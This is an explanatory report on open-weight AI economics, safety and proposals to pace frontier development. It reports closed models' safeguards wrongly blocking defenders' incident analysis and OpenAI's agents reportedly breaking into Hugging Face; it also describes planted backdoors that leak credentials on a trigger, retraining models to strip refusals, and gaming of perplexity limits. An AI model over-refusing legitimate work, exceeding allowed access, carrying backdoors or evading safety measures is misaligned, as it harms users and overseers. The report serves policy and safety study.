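In mid-2025, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter and about 96% of the spending. Nagle and Yue simulated what would happen if customers chose only by price and benchmark scores. For each week, they identified closed models with an open alternative that was cheaper and scored better on a benchmark, and moved all use of those models to the alternative. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, for instance, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00. The simulated switch lowered average prices by about 70%. In an estimated world market of $35.1 billion, the same reduction would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025.

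OpenRouter handles only about 1% of that market, so the total is a rough guess. It also assumes that customers lose nothing by switching. Nagle and Yue list many reasons why they might:

- Benchmarks may miss qualities such as reliability and safety.
- A company may have spent months adapting its software to one model.
- An established supplier offers someone to hold responsible when things go wrong.
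- Managers may not know about newer models, or may wrongly believe that a Chinese model running on their own computers sends data to China.

Better information would help only with the last of these. Nagle and Yue can't tell how much each one matters, but the weaker results of open models on private benchmarks suggest that at least part of the saving isn't real. Much of the rest would be a transfer from AI developers to their customers rather than new wealth.

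Many developers have since switched anyway. These are the shares of open-weight models on Vercel's service in 2026:

| Month | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% |

The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the September figures come from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Vercel's July figure counts only four Chinese laboratories, so if Vercel later began counting others, the rise was less steep than it looks. But there was a similar change on OpenRouter, where open models accounted for about 60% of tokens and 26% of spending by late September, according to OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*.

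Both services attract developers who like to switch models, which Vercel's customers can do by editing one line of code. These developers are a poor guide to how a bank or hospital with a long contract behaves. In Mozilla's report, 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57% had adopted open models. A company that runs its own model takes on the security, updates and hardware that a closed supplier would handle.

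Supporters often compare the value of open models to that of open-source software. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 that rewriting the most widely used open-source programs once would cost about $4 billion, but that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every company that used them had to write its own. Nagle and Yue estimate that open models saved their users only $350 million to $1.23 billion in 2025, compared with paying for the cheapest adequate closed model. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the $8.8 trillion is the cost of replacing all the software, while the estimate for open models covers one year's savings. The comparison also fails because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to run, whereas a model uses expensive chips every time it answers.

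### Where does the value go?

If the price of using a model falls to the cost of computing, most of what customers pay goes to the owners of data centres and, through them, to chip makers and electricity companies. Cheaper tokens haven't reduced total spending so far. In July, the average token price on Vercel fell by 13.6%, but customers bought 59% more tokens, so spending rose by 37%.

Running the strongest open models is expensive. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and answering questions would take more. Small businesses and poor countries benefit from being able to rent access in a competitive market, but they still have to pay whoever owns the chips. Smaller models help more. Arab48, an Arabic news site citing Reuters, says Meta designed its Muse Glimmer, with about 30 billion parameters,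 to run on a consumer's computer with one graphics chip.

Customers with valuable data also gain. AT&T trains open models further on its own records and says the resulting models match or beat closed ones on the tasks it needs. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects the businesses built around open models to earn far more in total than the closed laboratories, with the money spread across many firms. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion each within five to ten years. If he is right, open models would spread a great deal of value, but the leading laboratories would still stand to make a fortune.

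Leading developers can still charge a premium because customers pay most for the newest capabilities. More than half of the language-model requests on Vercel go to models less than two months old, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*. An open model that matches a leading model four months after its release makes that capability cheap, but by then the leader has a better model to sell. In July, Anthropic received 65% of the spending on Vercel for 30% of the tokens.

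That premium may be shrinking. By September, Anthropic's share of spending had fallen to about 32%, half its December level. OpenAI gained some of that share, rising from about 9% to 15%, so part of the drop came from competition between closed companies. Sales figures can't show whether openness would reduce what worries governments most, a military or scientific lead that might become decisive within months.

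### Does openness make anyone independent?

A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer decides, but it can lose access to a closed model. In June 2026, for example, a suspension related to export controls made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable on Vercel for three weeks.

But users still depend on whoever makes the next model, and that is increasingly a Chinese developer. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open language models, counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026 and 723 million of American ones. Chinese models process about two thirds of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter. Customers can avoid Chinese servers, and American-based companies handle 44% of the tokens that run on Chinese models. This protects customers' data and their access to the current version, but doesn't give them any say over the next one.

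Most of these models aren't open source in the strict sense, because their developers don't release the training data, code and methods. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains that without these, users can't reproduce a model, look for bias in its data or find out whether its developer trained it on copyrighted work. Many releases, including those from Mistral and Zhipu, carry standard licences that allow almost any commercial use. Meta's Llama has its own licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

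### Why do companies give models away?

Training a strong open model is expensive, and its developer can't charge people for downloading it. Using data from Hugging Face, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that developers' short-term benefits from openness cover less than half of the immediate costs, so companies must be hoping for later benefits.

Companies release open models for different reasons. Chinese laboratories can reach foreign customers who would never send data to a server in China. They also sell access to their own models, and Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 brought in significant money on Vercel at more than 11 times DeepSeek's price per token. Nvidia sells chips, and good free models give people more reason to buy them. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Nvidia and the American company Reflection both released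 models in October for businesses to run on their own servers. France's Mistral gives away some models and sells others.

The American and Chinese governments both encourage open models. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models could become global standards and so had geopolitical value. Senator Jim Banks has since urged the Trump administration to support American open models, warning of growing dependence on China. China's State Council included support for open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. Chinese laboratories may also receive state subsidies, though Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks outsiders probably can't find out how much. American chip controls hinder open models, because they limit the computing power available to the Chinese laboratories that make most of the best ones.

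### What if they stop?

A company that releases open models for strategic reasons will stop when its strategy changes. Meta was the best-known American supporter of open models until April 2026, when it released Muse Spark only as an online service. In August it published the weights of the small Muse Glimmer and said it would also publish those of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2. Alibaba became known for its open Qwen models but now keeps its strongest ones closed.

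Catching up with closed models may also get harder. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that trailing laboratories could once learn a lot by copying a closed model's answers, but that the most valuable parts of coding agents are the practice environments and instructions used in training, which are much easier to hide. Artzi adds that if open laboratories do rely on such copying, they depend largely on closed companies' spending. Widespread switching to open models could then reduce the revenue that pays for the closed models they copy.

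Supporters can reply that catching up with a leading model takes much less compute than developing it. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later with about an eleventh of the training compute, although the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. More developers can obtain that smaller amount of compute, so the supply of open models doesn't depend on any one of them.

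Governments could also pay for open models, as they do for basic research, because everyone benefits from a published model and nobody can easily charge for it. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its training code and details of its data. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly as many as Kimi K2.5 required. Apertus was much weaker, so a public laboratory would need more than computing power to keep up. It would also need steady funding, since 81% of the tokens on Vercel in July ran on models that had not been available there six months earlier.

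## Does releasing model weights make AI safer or more dangerous?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control who uses the model or for what. Supporters of open models think this makes the world safer, while critics think it makes attacks easier and a slowdown harder to arrange. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign. Four days after the letter, "Pacing the Frontier" called for a slower pace of AI development, and Willison (2026) names OpenAI's chief scientist among its signatories, although OpenAI had signed the letter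 defending open models.

### Why openness might make AI safer

Outsiders can study an open model without asking its developer. Some safety research requires the weights, such as retraining a model to see whether a dangerous ability comes back. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a reason why outsiders might help safety more than capability. Developers who overestimate what their system can do soon find out, because it fails at the task. They can fool themselves about its safety for much longer, so a second opinion is more useful on safety.

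But people can have a model's weights without understanding them. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's small Qwen models, using a public dataset and one rented chip. The altered model revealed a software project's credentials when its input contained a trigger. In a separate experiment, researchers planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behavior. A signature shows that the file is the one the developer published, but it can't show that the developer trained the model honestly.

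Openness can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models such as Claude, whose safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking and blocked it. They used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This is a single case, but it shows a weakness of closed models, since investigating an attack can look much like carrying one out. A closed developer could give trusted defenders a less restricted version, but the defenders would need its approval before the emergency began. The July 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft published, also cites open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many American military systems.

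Other supporters worry most about who controls AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks a few companies' proprietary systems will soon shape most of what people read and see. In a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he calls this considerably more dangerous than any catastrophe he can imagine from the misuse of open models. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for helping to found OpenAI in 2015. He argued that if everyone has AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest.

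### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has developed this concern into a broader position called d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised and democratic. Supporters want to speed up the development of technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, and to spread control of them widely. They hope this will make society hard to attack without putting anyone in charge of everyone's safety.

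Buterin, Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research and Andrew Trask of OpenMined contributed to the Foresight Institute's d/acc scenario, though the institute cautions that their help is not an endorsement. In the scenario, progress in science, government and infrastructure comes mainly from tools that help independent groups coordinate. The institute wrote it because people often invoked d/acc without describing what it would look like in practice. It also published forecasting questions about the scenario's milestones so people can judge how likely each one is.

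Supporting d/acc doesn't commit anyone to releasing every model. The verified firewalls that ARIA is funding fit d/acc well because they help only the defender. A general-purpose model also helps attackers, so releasing one fits d/acc only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The companies behind the July letter argued that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei doubts that this is enough in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

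Bostrom's more general objection is that if some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, the danger grows with the number of people who have it. Distributing it widely protects people against a tyrant but offers little protection against its most reckless holder. Suppose each holder independently has a one in a thousand chance of using it disastrously in a given year. The chance of a disaster that year is about 1% with ten holders and about 63% with a thousand.

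### What a developer gives up

Anthropic has disclosed that some customers used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Because Claude runs on servers Anthropic oversees, the company could see their requests, and it banned and reported them. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no company would have seen their requests.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the abilities a developer permanently loses when it publishes a model's weights: detecting misuse, fixing safeguards that turn out to be weak, choosing its users and withdrawing the model.

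The safeguards inside the model are also fragile. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing, usually without damaging its other abilities. A search on Hugging Face for the usual name for such models returns more than 8,000 results.

Microsoft and Nvidia advise businesses that run open models to add their own filters and monitoring. These safeguards protect a business such as a bank against its customers or its own mistakes, but they don't protect anyone against a person who downloads a model to do harm.

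### The marginal-risk test

A dangerous answer from an open model matters less if a search engine gives the same answer. The marginal-risk test therefore counts only what a release adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The effect of releasing a model's weights depends heavily on what people would use instead. An attacker who can't get a particular open model might use an older open model, a closed model with safeguards, or a textbook.

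Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. AISI tested it on 70 hacking tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that require an expert. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could attack simulated company networks by themselves. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. From these results, AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

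The release of GLM-5.2 therefore created no new hacking ability, but it made existing ability cheaper and available to people whom Anthropic might have banned. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Claude and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The fairest comparison may be with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model that anyone could already download. It was somewhat weaker than GLM-5.2 but cost only $1.19 per run.

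These results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company, because nobody was defending the simulated networks. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. If they use the best closed models to find and fix a flaw today, an open model that can find the same flaw six months later does less damage. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would have given open models similar skills between August and November, but AISI cautioned that it wasn't predicting this. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. The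 test used 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 couldn't complete the hardest stages, even though its safeguards didn't interfere.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it asked two questions, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means being able to give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second, a marginal-risk test, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

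*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to answer both questions. Its researchers simulated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They trained the model until it refused almost no requests, then trained it on biology problems and taught it to make better use of a web browser.

The retrained model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it beat o3 by one point. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It usually scored highest among open models, though often by a small margin. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological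 capability, and went ahead.

This was a much better test than counting how often the unaltered model refused dangerous questions. It probably exaggerated the difference between gpt-oss and its open rivals, because OpenAI didn't retrain the rivals in the same way. But most of the tests used harmless substitutes for the real work, and the researchers admit that a determined attacker might find better training data or tools. OpenAI also judged its own product. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that no outsider oversaw the decision and that the existing models used for comparison keep changing.

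That second objection describes the main weakness of the marginal-risk test. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous skills, and experts think serious danger begins at 60. A new model that scores 44 adds little risk, and so does another developer's later model that scores 48. After five such releases the best open model scores 60, although every release passed the marginal-risk test. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

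### Can safeguards survive release?

If a model never learns something dangerous, an attacker can't recover it just by removing the model's refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. One learned from ordinary data, while others learned from data stripped of documents that might teach facts useful for biological weapons. The researchers flagged documents using a list of technical terms. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8% of all documents. In a gentler version, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

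The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They remained resistant when the researchers tried to teach them the missing material with 305 million tokens of biology papers and up to 10,000 rounds of further training. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred rounds.

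Filtering can't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific summary with each question, the filtered models answered well. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's handling of dangerous topics, helped prevent this. But no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it relevant documents. They point out that someone who already has the right documents could read them without AI, so the model may not add much.

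The experiment has other limits. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the model tested, and nobody knows whether filtering works as well at that size. Multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. The 10,000 rounds took 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker could run many more. The researchers think assembling the training data would be harder, since the harmless substitute they used cost its makers more than $200,000.

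OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. When training gpt-oss, it filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. The model still scored about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Half the data may still be enough for a model to learn from.

Filtering is also likely to work better for biology than for hacking. Specialised facts about viruses appear in relatively few documents, but hacking draws on general programming skill. When gpt-oss failed hacking tests, it was mostly because it used its time or tools badly or stopped too soon. A developer can't leave those skills out of a model meant for ordinary programming.

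### What openness does to the race

Bostrom identifies two opposite effects of openness on the race to build advanced AI. One is that openness can reduce the advantage of winning. If developers expect to share the benefits even when somebody else builds it first, they have less reason to put speed before safety and may find it easier to cooperate.

Releasing model weights also brings competitors closer together. Suppose a leader is nine months ahead and needs six months to make its system safe. It can do the work and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to three months, doing the same work means falling three months behind. The leader also loses the option of using a safety method that makes its system slower or less capable. And the more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without any safeguards.

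Some supporters of openness hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts this, because systems built from shared code could all have the same flaw. His worry applies to open-weight models, since many businesses now build their products on the same few models.

Bostrom considered the closer competition an important danger, though he also expected outside researchers to help with safety and called his conclusions tentative. He was writing about code and scientific ideas, before anyone had released a powerful language model. Published weights reveal less, because they usually come without the training data and methods that a rival would need to build the next model. The rival would also need chips. Bostrom expected computing power to matter more once everyone had the same algorithms, and American laboratories have far more of it than Chinese ones.

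The effect of a release also depends on who publishes the model. If the leader releases its best model, it gives away much of its lead. If a follower releases a weaker one, the leader stays ahead, but everyone further behind catches up with the follower. Most of today's strong open models come from followers. Their main effect is probably to bring more developers within reach of the frontier, which matters more for any plan that needs every developer to agree than for the leader's next six months.

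Openness reduces the incentive to race only if developers trust it to continue. They can rely on weights that have already been released because nobody can take them back, but a promise to release the next model isn't binding, as Meta and Alibaba have shown. Bostrom considered a plan in which developers start open and become closed as AI becomes dangerous. This would allow more caution in the late stages of development, but rivals who expected the change would have little reason to count on a share of the benefits.

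### Open weights and a pause

A government can't collect the models that people have already downloaded, so the best open model on the day a pause begins sets the minimum capability available worldwide. People can keep improving that model with cheap additional training and better software. A pause can therefore do much more if it starts before someone releases a dangerous open model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would prohibit training such a model again. But they want to preserve access to current AI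 that is safe, and copies of gpt-oss would still be on people's computers.

The proposal's limits would catch someone training a large new model much more easily than someone altering an existing one. The attempt to retrain the Deep Ignorance models took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the usual rule of thumb for training compute. Monitoring would begin at a level almost 800 times higher. The proposal also restricts some AI research, but that rule would be hard to enforce against someone with two chips in an office.

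The proposal's limits on chips would have more effect on the largest open models. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. Someone would have to compress the model by more than half to run it at normal speed without being monitored. But gpt-oss-120b would fit on two chips, so these limits would not restrict smaller models, which keep getting better.

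Other supporters of restraint want to act before release. Aguirre would restrict the publication of powerful models. Amodei opposes banning open weights as a category, but wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The same test would probably be harder for an open model to pass, because a fair tester would have to assume that users will remove its safeguards, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss.

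American rules alone would not cover most of the strongest open models, which are Chinese. At a conference in Shanghai the day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi urged his audience to encourage open source, but he also warned about how fast AI was advancing. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that China may now need to limit open release. If Beijing did so for its own security, an agreement with Washington would be easier to imagine.

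### Would a delay be enough?

A developer could compromise by offering a model through its own servers first and publishing the weights later, if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, releasing four versions of increasing size over nine months while it watched for misuse. In July 2025 it postponed the release of gpt-oss to do more safety testing.

A short delay between launching a model and releasing its weights helps little if outside testers have to wait for the public release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and announced that the weights would follow at the end of the month. AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were public, by which time attackers could also download them. Giving testers the weights first would let them warn the developer while it could still withhold the weights from the public.

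How long developers should delay releasing a model's weights depends on the danger. A few months may be enough for software companies to fix the flaws that a new model can find. If Amodei is right about biology, that delay would hardly help against a new virus. Özcan and colleagues therefore want common standards for when a model is too dangerous to publish, along with better safeguards and a society better prepared for misuse. Today each developer decides for itself. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without comparable safety tests, so a longer delay by OpenAI would have gained little time.

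## What forms of restraint have been proposed?

A developer gains little time by delaying a release alone if its rivals carry on, so most proposals for restraint try to bind several developers at once. The proposals range from only preparing governments for a slowdown to stopping most frontier training worldwide. They also differ in what would trigger a limit, who would decide, and what would have to happen before it could be lifted.

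### Preparing to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July want the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They aren't asking anyone to slow down yet, but industry and governments could use the tools to buy time if capabilities began to outrun people's ability to control them. The signatories don't explain how anyone would recognise that moment, who would declare it or how long the slowdown would last.

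This vagueness probably made the letter easier to sign. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. According to Fist and Khan's *should we pace ai self improvement*, more than 1,300 employees eventually signed. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

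Anthropic was just as vague in June when it called for a way to slow or pause AI worldwide. Scientific American reports that the company suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine. Anthropic has since postponed training its next model, which is some evidence against his view.

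On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee safety, the Associated Press and others reported. None of these measures limits how capable a model may become. The accord is also voluntary, so if an auditor found a company breaking its own rules, nobody could use the accord to make it stop.

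### A limit based on predicting text

On 22 November, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that proposed a limit on the models themselves. Developers would agree not to go beyond this limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki would define the limit partly by log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code. Developers call this stage pretraining. To measure the result, engineers show the model text it hasn't seen before and record the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. They average the logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign:

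log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token. If a model gives the first correct token a probability of 80% and the second 20%, its score is about 0.92. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The percentages below are geometric means calculated from the scores, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

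| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model used for mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
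| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The scores have fallen by less than a quarter while the models' abilities have changed enormously. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be, and he admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Nobody can yet calculate the score at which a model becomes dangerous, but a limit could still give every company the same point at which to stop and run tests.

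Pachocki thinks the limit is urgent because AI may soon greatly speed up improvements in pretraining. When OpenAI gave its mathematical problems to the model that scored about 0.76, the model suddenly began solving questions that researchers had thought about for years. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would keep up. The limit would stay in place until developers reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, points out that he doesn't settle on a milestone, how to measure it or who would confirm that developers had reached it.

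### Why the scores are hard to use

Companies divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 104 for each. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, the first scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.65. The second seems to have passed a limit of 0.68, although it is no better at prediction.

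Companies could correct this by dividing the total by the number of words or characters, and OpenAI employees replied that this wouldn't be hard. The test text is a bigger problem. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores because the company's code is private, and rivals train on different mixtures of data, so any one test may suit some models better than others.

A limit would also give companies a reason to want bad scores. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks a developer could easily make a model's score worse while barely reducing the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would work, but thinks most other measures would be even easier to manipulate.

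Log-perplexity also does not measure what a model gains after pretraining, including the ability to reason at length before it answers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, so the scores may be more informative about the latest models.

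Even the size of an improvement is hard to interpret. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects smaller changes in the score to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach that minimum. He acknowledges most of these problems and would combine log-perplexity with other measurements. Log-perplexity seems a good way to track one company's progress in pretraining, but a poor basis for a common limit until companies agree on a test and add a measure of reasoning.

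### Limits relative to people

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave a broader reason for limits. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so they want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

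Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the test for the first threshold would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They also give governments no specific role, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

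Companies may need the government's help even to make such an agreement. Amodei noted in September that some forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

### A speed limit in law

Amodei wants Congress to set the rules. The legislation he outlined on 30 November has five parts:

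1. Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a powerful model or used it internally, and independent auditors would review the assessments.
2. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and could block their training or deployment.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as some banking supervisors work inside banks.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help build its successors.
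5. Companies would have to meet set safety standards before making their models more capable.

The proposed waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Anthropic already applies a 14-day waiting period to its new models but exempts safety research, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

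A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of recursive self-improvement. A 90-day wait would allow at most four rounds a year, a 60-day wait at most six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait at most 26. This rules out an intelligence explosion in which every round takes half as long as the one before. It still allows rapid progress, because engineers could keep using older models during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements, none large enough for the model to count as much more capable.

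Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating", as Common Dreams reports. He is right that a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days would not prevent this, but the agency could extend the wait, and the fifth principle could stop the most capable models altogether if companies failed to meet the standards. The law's strength would depend on how Congress wrote those standards and whether the agency used its powers.

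Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but worries that companies could satisfy its rules on paper. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law, and kept a separate one for its real decisions. He also reports that AI companies haven't given outside evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

### Rationing compute, old models and risk

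The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wants to restrict companies more directly. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four options for the American government in *How to pace the US frontier*. They had spent about a week on the options and called them tentative.

| Option | What companies would have to do | What would change or end the limit |
|---|---|---|
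| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, including unreleased ones | Rules that let training resume safely |
| Shares of compute | Spend, for example, at least 70% on serving customers and 25% on safety work that they publish | New measurements of what the best models can do |
| Older models only | Use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research | The government could allow more capable models over time |
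| Maximum risk | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below, for example, 1% a month | A company could advance if independent assessors judged the risk low enough |

They would start with the simplest option and move towards the better but harder ones, choosing either the compute shares or the rule on older models. The government could skip the pause if dangerous capabilities still seemed far enough away.

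With the suggested shares, a company with 100,000 chips would have only 5,000 left for everything else, including training more capable models. Auditors would check that the company had published its code and results, with limited exceptions, and wouldn't have to judge whether a project was about safety. A company would hardly want to give its rivals a valuable discovery about making models more capable.

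Reserving 70% of compute for customers also partly answers the objection that restraint would deprive people of AI's benefits. Hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models but would have to wait for better ones. The delay could still be a serious loss if the next model would have helped cure a disease.

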